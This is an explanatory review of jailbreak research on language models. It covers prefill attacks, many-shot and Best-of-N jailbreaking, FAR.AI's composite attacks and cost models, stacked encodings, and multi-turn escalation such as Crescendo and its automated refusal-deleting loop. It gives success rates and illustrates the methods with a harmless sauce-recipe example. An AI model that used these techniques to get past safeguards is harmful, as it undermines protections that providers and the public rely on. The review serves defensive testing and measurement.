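The model continues from prefilled tokens as if it had written them itself. Some providers allow prefilling because developers use it to control output formats, for instance by supplying the opening bracket of a data file. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its responses without permission.

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tests 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models, with five versions of each kind per request. An attack counted as successful only if two judge models both rated the reply as harmful and substantially helpful. When the attacker could try all 115 versions, at least one worked on nearly every request for almost all of the recent large models. Against the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking, the attacker succeeded on 75% of requests. Larger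 models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

The content of the prefill mattered a good deal. Across six recent models, generic agreement, such as "Sure, I can help you with that", averaged a 19.6% success rate, while agreement that named the request averaged 47.1%. More elaborate prefills did better. Models that reason before answering often produced the harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successes because the harmful content was typically well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or executable code.

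Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro, who calls the technique sockpuppeting, found far lower success rates in a 2026 test. Do reports making 420 attempts on each of 11 models, although the results table lists only ten. The attack succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 15.7%, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet at 8.3%, GPT-4o at 1.4% and GPT-4o-mini at 0.5%. Claude 4.6 Opus, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B scored zero because the provider's interface rejected the forged text.

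Those zeros result from the interface rather than the model. Amazon's service blocked prefilling on Llama-3.1-8B, but prefilling worked on the same model 77% of the time in an earlier study that Do cites. Do reports success rates per attempt, while Struppek and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of 115 attempts worked. The two studies also used different requests. Do tried to extract system instructions and malicious code, and one of the successes shown is a one-line script that makes a web page display a pop-up, a standard classroom example. Some of the variants also added a persona or an instruction override, so the 15.7% doesn't measure prefilling alone.

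Providers can stop prefill attacks more completely than most jailbreaks by rejecting any conversation that ends with text in the assistant's role. Anthropic removed prefilling from its Claude 4.6 models, and OpenAI's own interface doesn't allow it. In Do's tests, however, Microsoft's Azure service accepted the forged text for GPT-4o, so a company that uses a model through several services has to check whether each one accepts prefills. Software for running open models usually accepts them by default.

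### Many examples in one prompt

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker's prompt begins with a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one forbidden question after another. It ends with the question the attacker wants answered. The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. It became practical when developers increased the amount of text a model could process from about the length of an essay to that of several novels.

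In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 but that 256 worked consistently. For n examples, the results followed

−log P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + K,

averaged over requests. This is a power law: C sets the starting difficulty, α sets how fast extra examples help, and K is a floor. To take invented numbers, suppose α is 0.5 and K is zero. Four times as many examples would then halve the left-hand side, so a 1% chance of a harmful answer with 16 examples would become 10% with 64 and 32% with 256.

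The same kind of curve describes how models learn harmless tasks from examples. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that the jailbreak and ordinary learning from examples share a mechanism, which would make it hard to remove the jailbreak without damaging the useful skill. Larger models, which tend to learn faster from examples, were often easier to jailbreak this way. The examples did not have to match the final question's topic if they were varied enough. Ordinary safety training made harmful answers less likely at the start but did not reduce α, so an attacker could offset the training with a longer prompt. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports better results from screening and modifying prompts before the model received them, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

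*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B. *PANDAS* (2025) tested an improved version of the attack on five open models released after the original study. Its success rate passed 60% on the same Llama model with only 64 examples. But more examples did not always help, possibly because some developers had trained their models against many-shot prompts of a particular length. These are small models, so the results don't show how the largest commercial models of 2026 would respond.

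### Many versions of one prompt

Best-of-N resends a single request with random changes, such as scrambled letters or odd capitals, until one version works. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) tested it on 159 HarmBench requests, with apparent successes checked by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the plain requests when asked once. It answered 41% when given up to 100 altered versions of each request, and 78% with up to 10,000. GPT-4o answered 89% with up to 10,000 versions.

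No particular change to a prompt reliably jailbreaks the model. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. The changes help because they add variety. With 500 attempts, altered versions of a request succeeded at least 3.5 times as often as the unaltered request sent repeatedly.

Success again followed something close to a power law, this time in the number of attempts N:

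−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b).

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a value for b of about 0.28, so making ten times as many attempts nearly halves the left-hand side of the formula. The formula gives a success rate of about 62% after 1,000 attempts. For text prompts, Hughes and colleagues used results from 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. A defender could use such a forecast to estimate how often an attacker with more resources would succeed.

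In *Escaping Alignment*, Marco Biroli disputes that formula. He models each request as having its own difficulty, with a further random barrier for each altered version. Easy requests succeed first and hard ones remain, which produces a curve that resembles a power law but has an exponent that changes slowly with N. At large N, failed attacks become rarer faster than a fixed exponent predicts. That would fit Hughes and colleagues' observation that their own forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break. A safety team that trusted the simple formula could therefore underestimate a persistent attacker. Biroli's model correctly predicted results at 10,000 attempts from 100 or fewer, but only on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly with noise added inside the model instead of changes to the text. Neither study covers commercial models from 2025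 or 2026.

### Why published prompts fade

Once a prompt is public, the provider can train the model to refuse it and similar prompts, or add it to a filter. That probably explains why most of the old personas failed on Claude v1.3 and why DeepInception fails on GPT-5.1, although outsiders rarely know what a provider changed. Struppek and colleagues note that attackers often have to adapt prompt-based jailbreaks to each new version of a model.

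The weaknesses that these prompts exploit can remain after the prompts themselves stop working. A model still has to follow instructions and learn from examples, and safety training must cover each new skill it gains. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that larger models and more data would not fix this on their own. GPT-OSS-120B's low average failure rate shows that developers can block most known attacks, but the model still failed 82% of the time against one of them.

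A fixed set of prompts is good for finding such gaps. Because Fang and colleagues ran the same 30 attacks on every model, readers can compare models and see which families of attacks each one resists. Developers can also use the set for regression tests. But a low success rate may mean that the attack was poorly reproduced. When Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks from the papers alone, the average success rate was 66.5%, compared with 86.3% when they also had the original code.

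A fixed set of attacks still cannot show how well a model would resist an attacker who adapts. For such an attacker, the 94% success rate of one attack on GPT-5.1 matters more than the 29.5% average. *From Models to Services* notes that even simple adaptive attacks have succeeded almost every time against many safety-trained models. Struppek and colleagues compared standard and adapted attacks on Qwen3-Next Thinking. The best of their 23 standard prefills worked on about 32% of requests. A prefill that imitated the model's own reasoning about safety raised this to 54.8%, and cutting that reasoning short raised it to 83.8%.

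## Experiments with combined techniques

Combining techniques, such as a persona and a translation, might make an attack stronger than any of its parts, so a model that resists every technique on its own could still fail against two at once. Or it might just give the attacker many more prompts to try, some of which happen to work. Defenders could then solve most of the problem by blocking the individual techniques.

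### How a composite is built

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, builds its composites from a list of 67 primitives. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sort the primitives into four groups by what each contributes to an attack.

| Group | Number | What it does | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the forbidden request and can work as an attack by itself | A story in which a character needs the sauce recipe |
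| Augmentation | 21 | Adds context or pressure without containing the request | A persona, or a false claim of authority |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the text | An encoding, or a picture of the text |
| Follow-up | 6 | Adds a fixed message after the model's first reply | A request for more detail |

Testers have to settle details such as the file format before they can send a composite. They run and score the finished versions, which are called variants.

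Where the parts of a variant can go depends on the tester's access. A chatbot website's user controls only their own messages. A developer who connects to the model directly can usually also write the system instructions, invent earlier turns of the conversation, and define tools and their results. The developer might therefore put a persona in the system instructions, which models tend to prioritize over user messages, and the request in the user's message.

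Each variant has one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. The 21 augmentations can be combined in 2^21, or about 2.1 million, ways. Multiplying by 23 core strategies, 18 options for the transformation (including none) and 7 for the follow-up gives about 6 billion combinations. Some primitives don't fit together, and Timm and colleagues put the number of valid variants at over 10^8. They allow only one transformation because models often can't read text that has gone through several.

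Most of the primitives come from papers, code repositories and online forums. FAR.AI rewrote them because exact copies of published prompts tend to stop working. Adding to such a list is also getting easier. *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns a published jailbreak paper into a reusable test, using about 33,000 tokens per paper.

All of FAR.AI's variants are static. Timm and colleagues left out methods such as GCG because running a search against the target for every variant and request would have taken too many resources.

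### How FAR.AI tested 1,500 variants

FAR.AI drew 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. Both sets cover the 23 core strategies about evenly. The red-teamer decided what to add to each core strategy, leaving out primitives that rarely help, but did not tailor the variants to any particular model.

The targets were Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with their providers' safeguards in place. The 360 forbidden requests cover five risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. Half are technical requests with little or no legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half openly state a harmful aim. The researchers also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 at least once, and the other models each answered at most one, so the attacks account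 for nearly all the successes.

A variant counts as a universal jailbreak if its ASR is over 75% in at least one domain. Running every variant on every request and every model would have taken about 2.2 million prompts, so FAR.AI used a funnel that drops weak variants early. The funnel applies separately to each combination of variant, model and domain.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Share of successes needed |
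|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

The first stage used 240,000 prompts. Its threshold is low, at four successes in eight requests, because eight requests are a small sample. A variant with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing, so this stage rejects few good attacks. A variant with a true rate of 25% still passes about 11% of the time, and the later stages are meant to filter out such variants.

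The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each reply on how far it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of a checklist of harmful details it contained. A reply had to pass all three to count as a success. People who checked 600 replies found that the judge had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. Misses on that scale could easily hide universal jailbreaks, because a variant that really works on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, below the threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted.

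### Results

The percentages in brackets are shares of the variants tested.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random variants | Universal jailbreaks, expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists |

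The expert set was half the size of the random one, so the raw counts understate the red-teamer's advantage. An expert variant was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert variants also more often worked in three or more domains, while most universal jailbreaks from the random set worked in only one domain.

The red-teamer kept reusing the same favourite primitives, so many of the variants are closely related, and the 385 successes on Grok 4.5 represent fewer than 385 separate weaknesses. The ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a domain also ranked in nearly the same order by success rate for expert and random variants (rank correlation 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not find new kinds.

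FAR.AI also tested three slightly older models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. In biology, Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks among the expert variants, while Grok 4.5 had none. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3, and in some it did worse.

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four main models. Biology is also the domain where all four providers blocked most plain requests before the model could generate anything, which suggests that the input filters helped. But the judge missed a third of the real successes in biology, more than in any other domain, so that result is less certain than it looks. Claude Fable 5's provider blocked every plain request in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's provider blocked few plain requests about chemicals or explosives, yet that model had no universal jailbreaks there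 either, so input filters can't be the only reason it resisted the attacks.

### What the search costs

The $58 and $278 are simple averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on the random search of each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also modelled someone who tries variants one at a time and stops at the first that works. This attacker screens each variant on 8 requests and, if it succeeds on at least half, confirms it on a total of 103. With 103 requests, the attacker can usually tell an 85% success rate from a 75% one. The expected cost is

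c × (8 + 95s) × (V ÷ W) × R,

where c is the price of one request and s is the share of variants that pass the screen. V is the number of variants in the set, and W is the number expected to pass both steps, so V ÷ W is roughly how many the attacker must try. R corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful variants share no optional primitives and rises as they become versions of one idea, because a single weakness is harder to stumble on than ten.

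Screening saves a lot of money. If 10% of variants pass the screen, the attacker sends an average of 17.5 requests per variant instead of 103. By this model, a universal jailbreak costs $102–$206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307–$581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. Without the screen, it costs $719–$954 on Grok and $1,900–$6,200 on Gemini.

The models ranked the same under every setting tested, but the dollar amounts depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, lists cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, with a universal jailbreak costing $24. In the fuller cost model, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok had a universal jailbreak, at $206. Near-duplicates may explain part of the gap, since they lower a simple average but not the cost of finding the first success. The announcement also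 describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support that, because the $58 figure requires success in only one domain and Grok had no universal jailbreak in biology.

All of these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are useful for comparing models, but they are not market prices.

### What none in 1,000 means

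Finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants does not mean that none exist. Suppose a fraction p of all variants would work. The chance of drawing 1,000 that don't is (1 − p)^1000. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003.

By the rule of three, if n random draws produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3 ÷ n. So, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of the variants in FAR.AI's pool are universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, not accounting for any the judge missed. The pool has over 100 million variants, so 0.3% could still be 300,000 jailbreaks.

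The upper limit on the success rate is also much looser for any one kind of attack. FAR.AI spread its random variants over 23 core strategies, or about 43 each. Zero successes in 43 draws rules out only rates above about 7%, so a core strategy that worked in one variant out of 20 could have gone unnoticed.

The "over $14,000" in the results table comes from the same rule. It is the least an attacker would expect to spend if universal jailbreaks were as common as the limit allows. Timm and colleagues give the same figure, $14,200, for every combination of model and domain where they found no universal jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so readers can't use it to tell which combination is safest.

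The rule applies only to random draws from this pool. It does not cover adaptive attackers or the 500 expert variants, which were not drawn at random. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that expert testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had broken every system they tried, though the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

FAR.AI expresses the same reservation about its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it published with the results. The standard calls for developers to ensure that nobody can readily find a version of these known, static attacks that reliably works in the five domains. FAR.AI calls it a floor. A model that passes may still be insecure, but one that fails is open to attacks that competitors' safeguards, mostly layers of filters and monitors, already stop. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests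 that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

The models in the July results are no longer the newest. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of jailbreaking Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in a single attempt at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chemical figure was 1.4%. These are per-attempt averages across single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so they don't show whether either model has universal jailbreaks.

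### Chaining two techniques

FAR.AI measured how well composites work but did not publish success rates for the core strategies on their own. In May 2026, Bugnot and colleagues compared single techniques with combined ones. They tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple techniques on the 520 requests in AdvBench. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. The researchers chose these older models because newer ones might have blocked nearly everything, leaving no differences to study.

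For each technique, a language model rewrites the request according to fixed instructions. In a chain, it rewrites the request with the first technique and then rewrites the result with the second. No one adjusts the prompt afterwards, so this is combination at its crudest. Bugnot and colleagues call a chain successful if it passes two tests:

- Completeness means that both techniques are still recognisable in the final prompt. If the second rewrite erases the first, the result is really a single technique. Other models made this check, and they agreed with human labels about 92% of the time.
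- Validity means that the chain has a higher ASR than either technique alone. A reply counted only if it was unsafe and also did what the original request asked.

Between 5% and 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed both tests, depending on the target model. No pair outperformed its component techniques on all three models.

Many chains failed because one step damaged the other. Scrambling the characters first was especially destructive because it disrupted the second rewrite, often leaving no recognisable trace of that technique. Encoding a request before paraphrasing it also tended to lose one of the two changes. Techniques that work through meaning, such as a false claim about what the rules permit, survived much better. One of them was still recognisable alongside the other technique in an average of about 420 of the 520 prompts.

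Even when both techniques survived, they often did not reinforce each other. One group of pairs passed the completeness test on an average of 338 prompts but had an ASR of only 0.76%. In other chains, a strong technique made up for a weak one. A fictional setting alone had an ASR of between 47% and 70%, far higher than any other technique. Adding it to a weak technique raised the weak one's ASR substantially, but the chain usually did worse than fiction alone. In the few pairs whose techniques did reinforce each other, the second technique seems to keep the first one's context intact and add a different reason to comply.

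Even the figure of 5% to 14% may be too high. The researchers calculated each single technique's ASR from all 520 prompts, but a chain's ASR only from prompts in which both techniques survived. If the techniques survive more often in requests that are easy to jailbreak, this method overstates the chain's ASR. Some of these rates also come from fewer than 150 prompts, where chance can easily shift an ASR of 10% by two or three points. The validity test counts any improvement, so a few of the 132 pairs would pass by luck, which might help explain why none passed on all three models. On the other hand, a skilled attacker would write the combined prompt as a whole, and would probably do better than two automatic rewrites in a row.

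Validity also sets a low bar, because an attacker who knows two techniques can simply try both. Suppose that one works on 10% of requests and the other on 15%, independently of each other. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 23.5%.

A chain with an ASR of 20% outperforms each of its two parts and so passes the validity test, but it succeeds less often than trying the parts one after the other.

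However, the chain uses only one query, while the separate attempts use two. If the attacker sent the chain twice and the attempts were independent, the success rate would be 36%. Repeats of one attack tend to fail on the same requests, so the real figure would be between 20% and 36%. The two techniques may also overlap. If the weaker one works only on requests that the stronger one already breaks, trying both succeeds on only 15% of requests. A fair test would therefore need to give the chain and the separate techniques the same number of queries and count how many requests each approach breaks.

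### Stacked encodings

An older study comes close to such a test for one family of techniques. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, collected 20 ways of transforming text that software can reverse exactly, including ciphers, Morse code and reversed spelling. Because each step is reversible, so is any sequence of them. For example, "salt" spelt backwards is "tlas", and moving each letter one place along the alphabet then gives "umbt". To decode it, software undoes the steps in the opposite order. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are three transformations of a text s, then

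g(s) = f₃(f₂(f₁(s))), and g⁻¹(s) = f₁⁻¹(f₂⁻¹(f₃⁻¹(s))).

Sequences of two or three steps give thousands of possible encodings. The prompt explained the sequence to the target model, which may be why the encoded text remained readable, whereas FAR.AI found that chained transformations often make text unreadable.

A single random sequence did poorly on 320 HarmBench requests. With 25 random sequences per request, at least one succeeded on 83.8% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 88.1% to GPT-4o and 91.2% to Claude 3 Opus. The attack draws each sequence at random regardless of the model's earlier replies, although Huang calls it adaptive.

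Retrying explains much of that success. If attempts were independent, an average success rate of about 8% would produce 88% success within 25 tries. Huang also tried each of the 20 simple transformations once, unstacked, and succeeded on about as many requests as with a similar number of random sequences. A stacked encoding was therefore about as effective, on average, as a simple one. The 20 simple encodings together succeeded on far more requests than the best one alone, because different encodings worked on different requests. Stacking helped because the attacker never ran out of new encodings to try. The models tested date from 2024, and safety training has since covered many disguises, as Fang and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.1 showed.

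### Stronger attacks or a wider search

Huang, like Bugnot and colleagues, found that combining techniques without much thought mostly widens the search. FAR.AI's random variants fit this pattern. Even on Grok 4.5, only 63 of the 1,000 variants tested were universal jailbreaks, but testing that many was practical.

The expert set is the best evidence that combinations are a threat in themselves. More than three quarters of its variants were universal on Grok 4.5, so an attacker with the same experience would hardly need to search. Composites could plausibly be stronger than their parts because an encoding might get a request past a filter while a persona makes the model more willing to answer, and neither technique alone would be enough against both safeguards. Timm and colleagues therefore advise developers to test combinations as well as individual techniques.

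But comparing the expert and random variants doesn't isolate the effect of combining techniques, because both sets consist of composites. The expert picked better primitives. The five that the expert favoured most strongly all raised the success rate in the random set as well, while the random variants also contained primitives that had no effect or lowered it. The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak also exaggerates the gap. If many variants work on 65% of requests, a primitive that adds only 15 points turns them all into universal jailbreaks at once.

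On current evidence, the wider search explains more of the results than any special strength in combining techniques. The attack is still practical, since the search costs at most a few hundred dollars on a weakly defended model. The finding also suggests that blocking the most effective individual primitives would disable many composites.

FAR.AI may already have the data to determine whether two augmentations together raise the success rate by more than the sum of their separate effects, because it switched augmentations on and off independently in its random variants. The published report gives only the average effect of each primitive.

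## Experiments with gradually escalating conversations

FAR.AI fixed all its composite attacks in advance, but in an escalating conversation the attacker can choose each message after reading the model's last reply. Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan of Microsoft presented one such attack, Crescendo, at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

### How Crescendo works

The attacker opens with a harmless question about the general subject, then asks for a little more each time, building on what the model has just written. To get the house sauce recipe, an attacker might first ask the cooking assistant how restaurant sauces have changed. If the assistant mentions a few styles, the attacker asks more about one, then asks what gives it its flavour, and finally asks for the last answer as a set of instructions. No message mentions the house sauce, because the attacker refers to "that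 one" or "your last answer" and the assistant supplies the details.

An input filter that screens one message at a time has little to catch in a Crescendo attack, because the target model writes the material that makes a forbidden answer more likely. Many-shot jailbreaking also fills the conversation with such material, but the attacker has to write it, so a filter can look for it.

In *Crescendo*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) compare the attack to the foot-in-the-door technique from psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. To explain why it works, they point out that language models tend to continue patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. In one short test conversation, leaving out the opening question made the target model far more likely to refuse.

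The attack requires only ordinary access to a system that keeps the conversation history. The researchers first tried it by hand on seven systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with ten tasks and at most four attempts at each. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations of system and task. In two of the 69 successes, Gemini's output filter blocked the finished answer, and the researchers confirmed the result through an interface without the filter. After the attack succeeded in text, some chatbots also produced images that they would normally refuse to make.

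### The automated version

Microsoft's researchers also wrote software, called Crescendomation, that runs the attack without a person. It is now part of PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for red teams. In the original tests, GPT-4 served as both the attacker model and the judges. The software repeats five steps:

1. The attacker model reads the goal, its record of the conversation and the target's latest reply, and writes the next message.
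2. The target model receives that message with the conversation so far, and answers.
3. A refusal check looks for a refusal or a triggered filter. If it finds one, the software deletes the message from the target's history and the attacker model tries a different one. It can do this up to ten times in a run.
4. If the target did not refuse, a judge decides whether the reply accomplishes the task and scores it from 0 to 100. Another judge checks the first one's reasoning.
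5. The software adds the score and a summary of the reply to the attacker model's record, which guides the next message.

The table follows an invented run against the cooking assistant.

| Round | Target's response | Refusals so far | Exchanges in the target's history | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Answers | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | Refuses | 1 | 2 | – |
| 4 | Answers | 1 | 3 | 40 |
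| 5 | Refuses | 2 | 3 | – |
| 6 | Answers | 2 | 4 | 70 |
| 7 | Answers | 2 | 5 | 100 (success) |

The attacker model has a record of all seven messages, but the target's history contains only the five that worked, so it shows no refusals. People can also remove a refusal from the history in a chat window by editing the message that prompted it.

These deletions help more on some tasks than on others. When the researchers switched them off against GPT-4, one task still succeeded in every run, while others became much harder. Doubling the number of rounds only partly made up for the loss.

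The limit on messages per task is unclear. In the published pseudocode, a refused message uses up one of the ten rounds, which would limit the attacker to 100 messages per task over ten runs. But the researchers also tested ten rounds with up to 20 deletions, which makes sense only if refused messages don't count as rounds. In that case, the main tests allowed up to 200 messages per task.

### The results from 2024

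The main test used the 50 AdvBench tasks and allowed up to ten rounds per run. The researchers compared Crescendo with PAIR, many-shot jailbreaking, the Contextual Interaction Attack (which writes its lead-up questions before contacting the target) and Chain of Attack (which adapts its messages to the target's replies). The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | GPT-4, per run | GPT-4, per task | Gemini Pro, per run | Gemini Pro, per task |
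|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2 | 98 | 82.6 | 100 |
| PAIR | 40.0 | 76 | 33.0 | 80 |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0 | 86 | 35.4 | 88 |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6 | 82 | 42.4 | 92 |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0 | 22 | 24.0 | 24 |

The per-run rate matters more to an operator who can ban an account after one suspicious conversation. The per-task rate is closer to what an attacker could achieve by starting again after each failure. The per-run rate also includes some retrying, because a run counts as a success if any of its replies succeeds.

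With ten runs per task, most of the attacks come close to the maximum per-task rate, so this rate also hides differences between them. On GPT-4, Crescendo leads many-shot jailbreaking by 19 percentage points per run but only 12 per task.

The paper's abstract gives Crescendo's advantage over the other attacks as 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. These percentages match the gap in per-run success rates divided by Crescendo's own rate, not by the other attacks' rates. In percentage points, the gap is 16 to 34 on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro.

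Some of the other attacks were also at a disadvantage. The researchers ran Chain of Attack with its default settings instead of running it ten separate times, which is why its two rates are the same. They had no code for many-shot jailbreaking, so they rebuilt it from the paper. They used substitute examples, and fewer of them than its inventors recommend, which may have lowered its rates.

Crescendo again outperformed many-shot jailbreaking on another 100 tasks drawn at random from HarmBench. Against GPT-4, it succeeded in 63.2% of runs and on 91% of tasks, compared with 38.9% and 70% for many-shot jailbreaking.

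In a test of 15 tasks on five models, the quickest successful attack took fewer than five turns in 66 of the 75 task-model combinations. In 13 of those, it succeeded on the first turn, before the attacker escalated. Several of the tasks asked for political misinformation or swearing, against which the models' safeguards may have been weak. Claude 3 and Llama 2 generally refused more often than the others, but none of the five models resisted throughout. The small and large versions of Llama 2 performed almost identically.

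The researchers also sent the messages from successful conversations, unchanged, to other models. The messages still worked on most tasks, even though some referred to replies the new model had never given. They did worse than the adaptive attack, though, and almost never succeeded on a few tasks. A developer who tests only with recorded conversations would therefore underestimate the adaptive attack.

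All of these results are history, since developers have replaced every model in the study.

### What later methods change

Crescendo's attacker model improvises one message at a time. Later researchers changed how the attacker plans the conversation, responds to refusals, and hides the subject.

| Method | Main difference from Crescendo |
|---|---|
| ActorAttack (2024) | Plans several routes to the goal in advance |
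| GOAT (2024) | Chooses from a set of known jailbreak techniques at every turn |
| Deceptive Delight (2024) | Mixes the forbidden subject with harmless ones |
| Foot-in-the-Door (2025) | Adds smaller steps in between when the target refuses |
| X-Teaming (2025) | Divides planning and writing among several AI agents, and optimises the prompts |
| Echo Chamber (2026) | Plants hints early and gets the target to expand on its own replies |

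ActorAttack approaches a forbidden subject through "actors", which are people or things connected with it. To reach the sauce recipe, it might start with a former chef, a spice supplier or a food critic. If the target refuses on one route, the others remain open, so the method widens the search much as random composites do. It also softens questions that the target refuses. GOAT resembles a composite even more closely, because its attacker model can use a persona in one message and a hypothetical in the next.

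Foot-in-the-Door and Crescendo differ mainly in how the attacker recovers from a refusal. In Crescendo, the attacker deletes the refused message and tries another, while in Foot-in-the-Door, the attacker assumes the step was too large and tries an intermediate one. Echo Chamber relies even more on the target's own words. The attacker avoids naming the goal and asks the target to develop hints that have already appeared in the conversation.

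Deceptive Delight hardly escalates. The attacker asks for a story that links a forbidden subject to harmless ones, then asks for more detail. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, reported an average success rate of 65% within three turns across 8,000 cases. Such a short conversation gives a monitor few turns in which to detect a trend.

*AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) warns against ranking these methods by their published success rates. More elaborate planning may help, or it may just give the attacker more attempts.

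### Cisco's tests of newer models

The networking company Cisco has run some of the broadest multi-turn tests of recent commercial models. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. They tested the models without added system instructions or filters. Every model was vulnerable to some of the multi-turn attacks, with success rates ranging from 7.9% to 88.3%. The table shows results for seven of the models.

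| Model | Single-prompt ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

A model's resistance to single prompts was a poor predictor of its resistance in conversations. GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but failed more than twice as often in conversations. Attacks on Amazon's three Nova models had success rates 26 to 35 percentage points lower in conversations than with single prompts. Cisco had chosen many of the single prompts because they often work, which may partly explain why the Nova models did so badly on them.

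Switching on reasoning halved Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn failure rate. This is the clearest comparison in the study because the model and the test were the same. A company that turns reasoning off to save time or money could lose much of the model's resistance without realising it.

Newer and larger models were not consistently safer. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 16.2% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 11.2% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 failed about twice as often as its smaller Mini and Nano versions. Each model faced only about 470 multi-turn attacks, many of them in the same conversations, so a difference of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

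Conley and Chang divided the multi-turn attacks into five families: role-play, ambiguous or misleading context, reframing after a refusal, splitting a request into parts, and Crescendo-style escalation. Average success rates ranged from 20.0% for escalation to 29.9% for role-play. The choice of model mattered far more, with a gap of about 80 to 90 points between the weakest and strongest models within each family. Crescendo's lead in the 2024 tests does not seem to have carried over to these newer models, at least in Cisco's version of the attack.

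The multi-turn rates are percentages of attacks, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. If the conversations were of similar length, an ASR of 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 could mean that as few as 11% of conversations included a success, if all the successes fell in the same few conversations, or as many as about 54%, if no conversation had more than one. These rates are not directly comparable with Crescendo's per-run rates.

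The success labels came from Cisco's existing testing process, and Conley and Chang did not recheck them. Some categories are also less dangerous than others, and attacks succeeded 48% of the time for branded content but only 3.7% for bomb threats. A multi-turn attacker also gets more messages, so some of the higher success rate compared with single prompts may come from extra attempts.

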